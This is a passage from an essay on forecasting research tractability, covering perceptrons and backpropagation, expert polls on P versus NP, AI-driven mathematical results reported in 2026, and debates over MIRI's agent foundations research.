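A forecaster should give McDermott's change of mind more weight than criticism from outsiders such as Dreyfus, because McDermott knew the technical work and was giving up years of his own. Converts can overreact. In *On McDermott's First Critique*, Israel (1987) gave the example of the disillusioned Communist who becomes fiercer than any born conservative, though he thought McDermott too reasonable for that. The shooting problem was also weaker evidence than it seemed in 1986. Hanks and McDermott had called the logics they studied "inherently incapable"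 of this kind of reasoning, but the reviewer in a mathematical review of their longer paper, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*, judged this claim "at best, unproved".

In 1991 Raymond Reiter, building on other people's work, showed how to handle many cases in ordinary logic. His method uses one axiom for each fact, which lists everything that can change it:

- The gun is loaded after an event if and only if the event was loading it, or it was loaded before and the event was not unloading it.
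- Fred is alive after an event if and only if he was alive before and the event was not a shot from a loaded gun.

Waiting does not unload a gun, so the man in the original story dies. In Baker and Ginsberg's variant, only a shot from a loaded gun could have killed Fred, so the gun must have been loaded. A model with 100 facts now needs 100 axioms instead of 5,000. This approach works well when someone can list every cause in advance, as in a warehouse or a computer system, but nobody can do that for everyday life. In 1991, anyone who treated the frame problem as the main test of logic-based AI would have been encouraged, although Bar-Hillel's question about relevance was still open.

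### What perceptrons cannot compute

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, the best-known early neural network, was first shown publicly in the same year as the Advice Taker. *The Perceptron*, from the Indian Institute of Science, reports that the US Navy unveiled it in 1958 as a simulation on an IBM 704 computer, and that Rosenblatt called it a "self-organised machine that can learn". A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold, or 0 otherwise. Its learning rule adds the inputs to the weights when it wrongly outputs 0 and subtracts them when it wrongly outputs 1. If some set of weights would classify every example correctly, the rule always finds such a set after finitely many corrections.

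For some simple tasks no such weights exist. Suppose the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Let the weights be w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so θ is at least 0. Each input alone must give 1, so w₁ and w₂ are both greater than θ. Their sum is greater than 2θ, and so greater than θ, since θ is not negative. But the two inputs together must give 0, so the sum cannot be greater than θ.

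In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more general results. They studied perceptrons in which a layer of fixed detectors takes input from a picture. Each detector can perform any test on the points it is connected to, and only the weights on the detectors can change. Minsky and Papert proved that such a perceptron can decide whether the number of black points is odd, a task called parity, only if at least one detector is connected to every point in the picture.

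To see why, suppose that a perceptron computes parity for n points and that no detector looks at more than k of them. Parity depends only on how many points are black, so averaging the weights over every rearrangement of the points gives another perceptron that computes it. Its weighted total depends only on the number of black points, m, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. As m goes from 0 to n, the total must be above the threshold when m is odd and not above it when m is even. A polynomial needs degree at least n to alternate this often, so k can't be smaller than n.

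They also proved that a perceptron whose detectors each examine at most a fixed number of points, however high that number, cannot tell in pictures of every size whether the black points form a single connected piece. Success on small pictures therefore may not carry over to big ones, for which a perceptron may need impossibly large detectors.

The theorems do not apply to networks with a trainable layer in the middle. Such a network can output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One middle unit responds if at least one input is 1, another responds if both are, and the output unit subtracts the second response from the first. At the time, nobody had a good way to train the middle layer. Minsky and Papert gave their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" without a theorem to support it, and called for research to confirm or reject it.

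Other researchers were less careful. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of an online university course, contrasts the theorems with the false conclusions that researchers drew from them. For example, nobody knew an efficient way to train networks with several layers, and researchers came to believe that no way existed. According to the chapter, such mistakes set progress back by more than a decade, though this is hard to verify because researchers also lacked fast computers. The mistake still matters to a forecaster because Minsky and Papert's theorems didn't rule out the most obvious alternative, networks with several layers, whereas Gödel's second theorem had also blocked the alternatives to Hilbert's plan.

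### Backpropagation and ImageNet

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train the middle layers. They replaced the sharp threshold with a smooth function f, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. Let y be the output, t the correct answer and E = ½(y − t)² the error. If a middle unit has activity h and its connection to the output has weight v, the chain rule of calculus gives

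∂E/∂v = δh, where δ = (y − t)f′

and f′ is the slope of f at the output unit. For a weight w that links an input x to the middle unit,

∂E/∂w = δvg′x

where g′ is the slope of f at the middle unit. The middle unit therefore gets a share of the error in proportion to its influence on the output. The computer calculates these slopes backwards, layer by layer, and changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The whole calculation takes only a few times as long as computing the output.

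Rumelhart and his colleagues trained small networks to compute parity, among other tasks. Minsky and Papert's theorem was still correct, but these networks learned their own detectors and could take input from every point. Seppo Linnainmaa had already published the general method for computing such slopes in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970, one year after *Perceptrons*, and Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in the 1970s.

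In the 1988 edition of their book, Minsky and Papert answered that success on such small problems did not show that the method would work on large ones. Their objection, which Bar-Hillel had made earlier, remained reasonable for more than twenty years. Networks learned to read handwritten digits and play backgammon, but in the 2000s most computer vision researchers preferred other methods.

The decisive test came in 2012, in a competition based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each system had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as an error if the right label was not among the system's five best guesses. A neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won with an error rate of 15.3 percent. The runner-up had a rate of 26.2 percent, about the same as the previous year's winner. The network had 60 million weights, and they trained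 it with backpropagation on 1.2 million photographs, using two graphics processors for five to six days.

### What a forecaster could have known in 1970

A lack of computing power explains much of the delay, though perhaps not all of it. In a discussion of Yuxi Liu's *The Perceptron Controversy*, one commenter argues that 1960s hardware could have trained networks like those of the 1990s. In 1962 the Stanford Research Institute had built MINOS II, which stored weights in magnetic cores. A version with 10,000 weights, each updated 10,000 times a second, would perform 10⁸ operations a second. The backgammon network TD-Gammon took about 2 × 10¹³ operations to train, which such a machine would complete in a little over two days.

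A computer engineer objects that the circuits would have been too expensive, because a network has to read all its weights to produce each output, whereas ordinary software can reuse one small processor. He adds that the networks of the 1990s had few practical uses. On either view, the 2012 result was not achievable in the 1970s. Training that network took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, or nearly 160 years at the speed of the imagined machine. The training data did not exist either, because the makers of ImageNet collected photographs from the internet and paid people online to label them. If researchers had had backpropagation in 1970, they might have solved more small problems, but the argument about large ones would have continued.

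The two research programs looked alike on most of the signals a forecaster might have checked. Both had vague aims and impressive demonstrations. Each had a theorem that its method would find a solution if one existed, but neither theorem usefully limited how long that would take on hard problems. By Lakatos's standard, neural networks would have scored worse than logic-based AI during the 1970s, though he allowed that a program that scored badly might recover.

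A forecaster would have done better to ask how much each approach stood to gain from faster computers. If a search for a proof has ten options at every step, a machine that is a thousand times faster can look only three steps further. If computers doubled in speed every two years from 1970 to 2012, they became about two million times faster, enough to look six steps further. Good heuristics can extend the search, but people have to find them, just as people had to write Cyc's rules. The computation needed to train a network grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of examples. The same increase in speed therefore makes it possible to train a network with a thousand times as many weights on two thousand times as many examples.

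In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore described the rapid growth in the number of components on a chip, so a forecaster in 1970 could have done this calculation. It would have been a good reason to think a common-sense reasoner based on exhaustive deduction was less likely to succeed. It was a much weaker reason to bet on neural networks, since nobody could yet train one with several layers or check whether larger ones performed better. The evidence in 1970 justified doubt about both approaches, but it was a mistake to treat the doubt about networks as a settled result.

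Logic now has an important role in AI, though not the one McCarthy planned. Neural networks can write long mathematical proofs, and the computer language Lean checks them step by step, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. This avoids the search explosion because the work of checking depends on the proof itself, not on how many other proofs were possible. It also avoids Bar-Hillel's question, since the network chooses the relevant facts. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, as the logicists had to with their axioms.

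## How accurate have experts been about which problems can be solved?

Most of the researchers who argued over logic and perceptrons never attached a probability or a date to their views, so nobody can score their accuracy. Theoretical computer scientists have left a better record, much of it about P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Here "quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Fortnow (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group by looking at 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible one. If P = NP, a quick method exists for this problem and for tens of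 thousands of others.

A theorist can be sure of the answer to a problem without knowing when anyone will prove it. In *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, Barak (2012) thought a proof that P ≠ NP might be decades or more away, but argued that computer scientists should not ignore the evidence for the claim in the meantime. He tended to agree with the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson that in other sciences, P ≠ NP would already be considered a law of nature.

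### Three polls on P versus NP

William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, asked his colleagues both questions in 2001, 2011 and 2018. He published the first results in *The P=?NP Poll* (2002) and compared all three polls in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* in 2019.

| Published | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Settled before 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
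| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 62 | 2030s |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 81 | 2080s |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 84 | 2050s |

Support for P ≠ NP rose from 61 to 88 percent between Gasarch's first and third polls, but part of the rise comes from a change in how he asked. In the first poll, 22 people gave no opinion. For the third, he used an online form that offered only two answers.

The predicted dates are much less stable. The medians in the table count everyone who gave a date or at least said whether they expected a solution before 2100. They moved later by about fifty years and then back by about thirty, although Gasarch saw little or no progress on the problem between the last two polls. In the first poll, 17 of the 79 people who answered this question expected a solution before 2020. They included Juris Hartmanis, one of the founders of complexity theory, who said 2012, and László Lovász, who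 said 2017. Another respondent remembered saying in the mid-1980s that the problem would be solved by 1990 "for sure". Fortnow chose 2050 but called any guess meaningless. In the third poll he said he would always answer "50 years in the future", which amounts to assuming a constant hazard rate.

Forecasts from base rates also varied. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019) reports that in 2010 New Scientist used 18 solved conjectures to estimate a 50 percent chance that the P versus NP problem would be solved by 2024. In 2012, Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette studied 144 conjectures, of which 84 were still open. They could not reject a constant solution rate of 1 percent a year, which gives a 13 percent chance over the same 14 years. The problem was still open at the end of 2024, so the first forecast has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.02. A single outcome is weak evidence about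 which method is better, but New Scientist was wrong to leave out unsolved conjectures.

In 2019 Gasarch also separated experts, meaning people known to have thought seriously about the problem, from everyone else. The experts were more likely to believe P ≠ NP (99 percent, compared with 87 percent of the others) but less likely to expect a solution before 2100 (55 percent, compared with 69 percent).

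These two opinions are in tension. Gasarch asked believers in P ≠ NP to imagine that three respected theorists told them the problem had been solved, but not which way. Of the 89 who answered, 17 switched to P = NP. This was reasonable, because one clever algorithm would be enough to prove P = NP. Suppose someone gives P ≠ NP a 90 percent chance, and thinks a proof has a 0.1 percent chance of appearing this year if it is true and a fast algorithm a 1 percent chance if it is false. If they then hear that the problem was solved this year, they should lower their estimate for P ≠ NP to 47 percent.

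### Ryan Williams's probabilities

Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist who has proved some of the best-known recent results in his field, published probabilities for many of the field's open questions in a 2018 paper, "Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity". He put the probability that P ≠ NP at 80 percent. He warned that the numbers were not rigorous and that their order mattered more than their exact values.

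Fortnow argued in *NP is Hard* (2018) that Williams's 20 percent estimate for P = NP was nearly 20 percentage points too high. People who doubt P ≠ NP often cite past surprises, which he compared to expecting a lottery ticket to win because other tickets have won. He said the field's major surprises all came in its first two decades, with none on that scale since the early 1990s. He also rejected the argument that P = NP is likelier because theorists have found more algorithms than proofs that none exists. Such proofs are harder to find because they must rule out infinitely many algorithms, while a single algorithm is enough to show that a problem is easy.

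Nobody can score either man on P versus NP yet. But Williams's paper also covered the exponential time hypothesis, or ETH, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a formula such as

(x or y or not z) and (not x or z or w)

comes out true. Each bracket contains at most three variables or their negations. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices to try. Researchers had found algorithms for 3-SAT that take about 1.31ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.39n). According to ETH, improvements of this kind must stop somewhere, because there is a number c greater than 0 such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. A stronger version, SETH, allows k variables in each bracket. It states that no algorithm taking 2^(0.99n) steps, for example, can work for every k.

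Any proof of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) would also prove that P ≠ NP, which is a major open problem. Theorists have instead assumed ETH to show that many other problems are hard. *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (2025) describes ETH and its stronger form, SETH, as "widely believed to hold".

### The refutation of ETH

Both hypotheses are false. In late October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that works for every fixed k. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, the number of steps is

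2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

where O hides a constant. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any positive c. It shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is still 0.75 when n is 2⁶⁴, and 0.31 when n is 2¹⁰²⁴. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers that people already use.

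Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that a third standard assumption had been refuted earlier the same month. Theorists had thought that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps, but Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams did it in n^1.9992.

Ryan Williams had given ETH a 70 percent chance of being true and SETH 25 percent. His Brier scores are 0.49 and 0.06, an average of 0.28, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent to both. Someone with the common view who gave both 90 percent would score 0.81. This is only one test, since refuting ETH also refutes SETH. Still, Williams correctly doubted SETH when most of his colleagues believed it.

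He had held that opinion for years. In a talk from about 2014, *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, he said that he believed SETH was false and that this was a minority view. His repeated attempts to refute it had failed, but they led him to a faster algorithm for finding shortest paths and a celebrated theorem about circuits. He thought the belief would have been useful even if SETH were true. His experience shows that a research aim can be worth pursuing for its by-products, even if it isn't reached.

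His figures also show how hard it is to keep probabilities consistent. P = NP would make ETH false, so his 30 percent for ETH being false must include his 20 percent for P = NP. If he had learned only that ETH was false, he should have raised P = NP to 20/30, or 67 percent. The actual refutation is weaker evidence than that, because the algorithm is barely faster than ETH allowed and gives nothing new for other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem. Even so, a theorist who was 99 percent sure of P ≠ NP because nobody had found fast algorithms should now be a little less sure, since theorists had the same kind of evidence for ETH. In the 2002 poll Richard Karp, a pioneer of the field, admitted that the failure of all efforts to find such algorithms was the only argument he could offer for P ≠ NP.

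### Unique games and arithmetic progressions

Gasarch has also recorded his own guesses. The unique games conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable must be given a colour from a fixed set. Each constraint links two variables, and the colour of one determines the colour the other must have. If some colouring satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find by colouring one variable and following the links. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that the task becomes extremely hard once a few constraints must fail. He proposed that, with enough colours, even distinguishing puzzles where 99 percent of the constraints can be satisfied from those where at most 1 percent can is as hard as any problem in NP.

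In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch recalls that in 2006 he expected a proof of the conjecture by 2011, in 2016 he expected one by 2026, and at the start of 2026 he expected one by 2046. OpenAI's model proved it in 2026, so two of his three guesses were correct. He takes little credit for the last one because he had been thinking of 10 to 20 years and the proof took seven months. A forecast with a deadline that far away is easy to get right and not very informative.

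*Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026) is Gasarch's list of other surprises from OpenAI's October release. Two of them show how he had reached his expectations:

- Paul Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured that if the reciprocals of a set of positive integers add up to infinity, the set contains evenly spaced sequences of every length. Thomas Bloom and Olof Sisask proved this for sequences of three numbers in 2020, and the proof was hard. Gasarch thought people might manage four numbers and that anything longer was out of reach. OpenAI's model proved it for every length.
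- How many colours does it take to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart match? In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four are not enough, using a network of 1,581 points. When Gasarch heard that OpenAI had ruled out five, he assumed that its model had searched for a bigger network. It had instead extended the study of "measurable" colourings, a subject on which Kenneth Falconer had published in 1981.

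Gasarch had judged both problems by how people were trying to solve them. This is a natural way to use solved special cases as an early signal, but it measures only how hard one approach is. He was not mistaken about what was true. He writes that another result, a better lower bound on van der Waerden numbers, did not surprise him, but that he was surprised someone had proved it.

Experts do sometimes foresee both the answer to a problem and how it will be found. *Watching Over the Zeroes* (2018) describes a conjecture from 1885 that would have implied the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians began to doubt the conjecture in the 1940s, and by the late 1970s they were convinced that better algorithms would make it possible to compute a refutation. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele published one in 1985 and credited better algorithms. By then, however, specialists knew what the refutation would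 look like and needed only a way to compute it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, where the real part is ½. Mathematicians had long known that the real parts lie between 0 and 1, but could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. Two partial results were reported in 2026. According to a Wikipedia passage that Gasarch quotes in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026), researchers working with Claude proved in August that at least two-thirds of the zeros are on the line. In October, there was news of an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is that none of these zeros is more than 3/8 from the line.

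The second result limits how far the number of primes up to n can differ from the standard estimate. Apart from slowly growing factors, the error is at most n^(7/8), whereas the full hypothesis gives n^(1/2). For n = 10¹⁶, that is 10¹⁴ compared with 10⁸. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, nevertheless thought the weaker result already had most of the full hypothesis's implications for number theory. When someone at a dinner on 19 November asked whether an AI proof of the full hypothesis was still several years away, he cited the October result and replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

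The next morning he woke to the news that Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof also covers the broader generalised Riemann hypothesis. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, explains that mathematicians ran several checking programs on it and confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly. People still cannot read the argument. Alpöge's attempt to write it in ordinary mathematical prose passed 250,000 pages, and Alberto Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, quotes Alpöge calling that version an "unreadable travesty of slop".

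Most recorded forecasts of when the Riemann hypothesis would be settled were far off. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions, gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of the year. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. One of the few people to get it right was an anonymous reader of Aaronson's blog, who had bet a penny that someone would settle the hypothesis by the end of 2027. Many people make bold predictions in blog comments, so one success is not evidence of skill.

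### What barrier results rule out

Theorists have more than intuition to support the view that P versus NP is hard. They have proved three barrier results, each showing that a whole family of methods cannot settle the problem. *P =? NP* (Aaronson, 2017) surveys these results.

The relativization barrier, from 1975, uses oracles, imaginary devices that answer a certain kind of question in one step. Suppose an oracle holds a secret list of strings of 0s and 1s, and the problem is whether the list contains any string of length n. One question to the oracle is enough to confirm that a given string is on the list, but finding such a string is hard. For n = 100, an algorithm that asks n² questions can try only 10,000 of about 10³⁰ strings, so the list can always contain one that it missed. With a suitable oracle of this kind, P ≠ NP. But with an oracle that can solve much harder problems than those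 in NP, every problem in NP becomes easy, and P = NP. Some proofs, such as Turing's argument about machines that stop, would still work if every computer had the same oracle. A proof of this type can't settle whether P = NP, because it would give the same answer with both oracles.

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found the natural proofs barrier in the 1990s. To show that no small circuit can compute a certain function, theorists usually look for a property that the function has and that no function with a small circuit has. In most of their proofs, which are called natural proofs, the property is also common among random functions and easy to test for. But cryptographers rely on functions that small circuits can compute and that no fast test can tell from random ones. The property would provide such a test, so if this kind of cryptography is secure, no natural proof can show that P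 ≠ NP. According to *A Panel on P vs NP* (2017), for example, a natural proof that discrete logarithms are hard to compute would make them easier to compute.

Around 1990, theorists got past the first barrier by turning logic into algebra. They replaced "x and y" with xy and "not x" with 1 − x, which let them substitute numbers other than 0 and 1. In 2008, Aaronson and Avi Wigderson proved that this trick is not enough to settle P versus NP either. This third barrier is called algebrization.

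These theorems concern the methods, so they are better evidence about tractability than a feeling of difficulty. But they leave open whether P = NP, and they don't show how long it will take to find a method outside the three families. Williams found one in 2010 for a much easier problem. He designed a slightly faster way to test a weak type of circuit, called ACC⁰, and the next day used it to prove that such circuits cannot solve every problem in NEXP, a class far larger than NP. In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson takes the effort behind that theorem as a weak hint of how much work P versus NP would require. He was unsure whether to estimate the time in decades, centuries or millennia.

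Gasarch has considered whether AI systems' failure to solve a problem for ten years could serve as a fourth, informal barrier, suggesting that known techniques are not enough. He thinks this is probably not a safe assumption, because AI may miss connections between known ideas and companies may lose interest in the work.

### Fortnow's forecast of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, two weeks after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Fortnow repeated his long-held views that P ≠ NP and that he will not live to see a proof "by man or machine". He argued that a proof has to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every setting of the weights in a neural network, and that nobody understands computation well enough to begin. He therefore compared setting AI to work on the problem to asking many cavemen to cooperate on reaching the moon.

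A reader called Patrick replied that AI may soon do hundreds of years of mathematics in months, so Fortnow would need to be confident that people could not solve the problem in centuries. He added that proving the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres had once seemed to require ruling out every possible arrangement, but mathematicians eventually proved it.

The results of 2026 count against Fortnow's first reason as well. Ruling out five colours for the plane means showing that every one of infinitely many colourings fails, and OpenAI's model did that. His second reason is stronger, since the barriers support it, and none of the other problems in this section had comparable theorems showing the limits of the usual methods. Andy Klapper, a respondent to the 2002 poll, made the related point that he knew of no plan for P versus NP whose steps, if completed, would settle it, whereas he thought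 there were such plans for the Riemann hypothesis and the classification of finite simple groups. ETH was a central assumption, and if its refutation shows that theorists understand computation poorly, it supports Fortnow's view that a proof is far off but also weakens the case for his confidence that P ≠ NP.

Fortnow's record on timing is mixed. People who expected P versus NP to stay unsolved have been right for more than fifty years. But on 1 September 2026, Fortnow told Gasarch that it might be a while before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, and Gasarch agreed. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem a week later. In November, Fortnow wrote that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, but he made an exception for P versus NP. The exception may be justified, but 95 percent confidence that no proof will come in the next twenty years would be hard to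 defend from that record.

### The problems or the solver?

The forecasts that failed in 2026 may have failed because experts misjudged the problems or because they did not foresee a new kind of solver. Several respondents to Gasarch's 2018 poll did foresee one. Ryan Krusinga expected AI to bring a solution to P versus NP sooner than people thought. Oliver Friedman predicted that a neural network would find the proof for P versus NP, and that people could verify every step but would have no intuition for why it was true. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis closely fits that description. Such answers were rare, and Fortnow admits that in 2022 he did not imagine AI finding proofs within five years.

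In March 2025 Daniel Litt, an algebraic geometer at the University of Toronto, bet at three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to produce papers as good as the year's best on its own and at a cost similar to that of human experts. In early 2026, before most of the results arrived, he wrote that he now expected to lose. He had learned how fast AI systems were improving, but nothing new about particular open problems.

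But experts also misjudged the problems themselves. They were wrong about whether ETH was true, and no forecast about AI would have corrected that. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler refutations within days of OpenAI's, which suggests that human theorists could have found a proof earlier if they had looked in the right place. Few were looking because most did not expect a refutation to exist.

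How accurate experts were about the Riemann hypothesis may depend on a proof that has received much less attention. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians a proof written without AI. Mathematicians are still working through the 900-page draft. If it is correct, the experts who expected the hypothesis to stay open for decades underestimated human mathematicians as well as machines.

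## Does the subject have simple laws to find? Two disputes in AI alignment

Fortnow can cite barrier theorems when he says a proof about P versus NP is far off. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have no comparable results showing which of their aims are out of reach. They have disagreed for years about two research programs. In agent foundations, researchers look for a mathematical theory of rational agents. In ambitious mechanistic interpretability, they try to work out everything a neural network has learned to compute and how it does so. Critics doubt that either subject has laws simple enough for people to find. Supporters and critics also disagree about whether success would be useful and whether it would come in time, and these disagreements often explain more of the dispute than the doubt about simple laws does.

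### A theory of rational agents

From about 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, pursued agent foundations, the search for a theory that would apply to any highly capable AI, however it was built. Textbook decision theory describes an agent that stands outside the world it reasons about and instantly knows everything its beliefs imply. A real machine is part of the world, has limited computing power, and may one day design its own successor. MIRI asked how such a machine should form beliefs, make decisions and judge what to trust.

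These questions quickly become mathematical, as the problem of trust shows. Suppose a machine will build a successor only if it can prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the machine must prove from those axioms that whatever they prove is true. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out, because a consistent system of this kind cannot prove even its own consistency.

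MIRI's best-known result concerns uncertainty about mathematics. In standard probability theory, every theorem must have probability 1, even if nobody has proved it. But a person who has not calculated the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π can reasonably say there is a 10 percent chance that it is 7. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues asked what makes such a probability reasonable.

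Their answer uses an imaginary market. Each day a reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every mathematical statement, and a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. The traders are all the programs that can decide quickly what to buy and sell. A theorem prover slowly works through the consequences of the axioms. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below a fixed amount. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit the market.

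Suppose the reasoner kept pricing statements of the form "this digit is a 7" at 0.30, but only a tenth of them were true. A trader who sold one share in each would gain 0.20 per share on average, and could do so forever. A logical inductor must therefore stop making this mistake, even if it can't calculate the digits in time.

Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that an algorithm can produce such prices. It simulates a growing list of traders, limits what each can lose, and adds up their orders. If the traders as a group would buy a share at 0.4 and sell it at 0.6, and their orders change smoothly with the price, at some price in between they do neither. A fixed-point theorem extends this to many statements at once, so there are always prices at which the group can make almost no profit from the day's trading.

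Under this one condition, the prices settle down to consistent probabilities, and the reasoner learns to predict patterns among theorems long before it can prove them. The reasoner also becomes confident that its axioms yield no contradiction in any proof up to a given length, without checking all those proofs. Researchers had looked for several of these properties separately, and defenders of the structural view take unexpected links like this as a good sign. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and the theorems set no practical limit on how long the reasoner takes to become sensible. Robinson's theorem about resolution had the same weakness. Logical induction is also mainly about beliefs, so its success is weaker evidence that there are equally neat laws for goals and decisions.

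### Momentum or fitness

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that enthusiasm for such work comes from a mindset he called realism about rationality. Physicists can define momentum with an equation and prove things about it. Evolutionary fitness is just as important to biology, but nobody can calculate it from a short formula, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. Ngo thought MIRI's supporters expected rationality to resemble momentum. For example, they found it natural that there should be one ideal decision theory. He expected rationality to be more like fitness, mainly because intelligence in people, animals and neural networks is so messy. He said he was explaining his view more than justifying it, and granted that mathematics has a good record of describing the world.

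One defender of the program replied that messy examples can still obey a simple theory. Nobody expects a short equation for the coastline of Africa, but there may be a fairly simple theory of which continents a planet can have. Another reader objected that algorithms tend to get more complicated as they get better. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. Faster methods take about n^2.8 and n^2.4 steps, and each is more complicated than the last.

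The defender answered that either some simple method comes close to the best possible speed, or better methods get more complicated without end, and that mathematicians should be able to prove which is true. The defender would count either result as a theory, which makes this view hard to refute. A proof that better methods get more complicated without end would also be little help to someone trying to understand a particular AI system.

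Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, thought rationality was probably closer to fitness than to momentum, but he told Ngo that the program did not need it to be like momentum. Biologists have learned a great deal from the theory of evolution, including why animals help their relatives, without a formula for the fitness of each organism. Demski wanted an equivalent theory for agents. He also denied that MIRI studied only perfect reasoners, since logical induction is about how a reasoner with limited computing power improves.

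Ngo conceded in 2020 that his essay had confused how intelligence works with what it is, and he restated his doubt. He argued that even if researchers find out what intelligence is, their theory may not make sense for unlimited intelligence, which is where MIRI mostly began. Einstein made progress by imagining travel at extreme speeds, but Ngo was not sure that anyone could have discovered evolution by imagining organisms with unlimited offspring, and he doubted that "perfect fitness" means anything. This narrower disagreement is about whether to start from an ideal reasoner and add limits or to start from the minds that exist.

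### Would the theory help, and in time?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that MIRI's strategy needed three claims to be true: that people can learn more about rational agents, that this knowledge would help them build AI systems they understand better, and that it would come soon enough to affect real systems. Shah agreed with the first, partly agreed with the second and rejected the third.

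Shah doubted that a theory of rationality would be useful because of how engineers build complicated things. A programmer can write a search engine without thinking about logic gates because the theory of logic gates is almost perfectly precise, so people can stack many layers of design on top of it. A less precise theory supports only conclusions a few steps away from it. For example, the theory of evolution can explain why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective, but nobody builds machines on top of it. Shah suggested that he and Demski really disagreed about whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to build on in this way, and Demski accepted this description.

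Shah and Demski hardly disagreed about deadlines. Demski was also pessimistic that the theory would arrive in time, but he was even more pessimistic about making AI safe without it. This difference can lead to opposite choices about funding the work. For example, suppose both men give Shah's three claims chances of 90, 50 and 10 percent, each assuming that the previous ones are true. The chance that all three are true is then 4.5 percent, so if success is worth 100, the work has an expected value of 4.5. Someone should fund it if they think the same people could achieve only 1 by doing other safety work, but not if they think those people could achieve 10.

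In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, published an assessment of MIRI's work. He gave the work very roughly a 25 percent chance of applying to real AI systems. He noted that it had few supporters among AI researchers, and he thought it more promising to train AI systems to learn how people reason. Most of his doubts concern the work's usefulness, since even a finished theory might not fit the systems that machine learning produces. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI 3.75 million dollars later that year, partly because an outside machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably. The grant was consistent with Dewey's low estimate, since the work could still be worth pursuing.

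MIRI later moved away from the program. In 2017 it began a separate line of research, most of which it kept private, and in 2020 it reported that its senior researchers had largely lost hope in that work. In January 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities, arguing that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations team left the same year. These decisions were mostly judgements about how much time was left. MIRI did not report a barrier result or anything else showing that the theory was impossible, so its withdrawal is not strong evidence about whether the theory exists.

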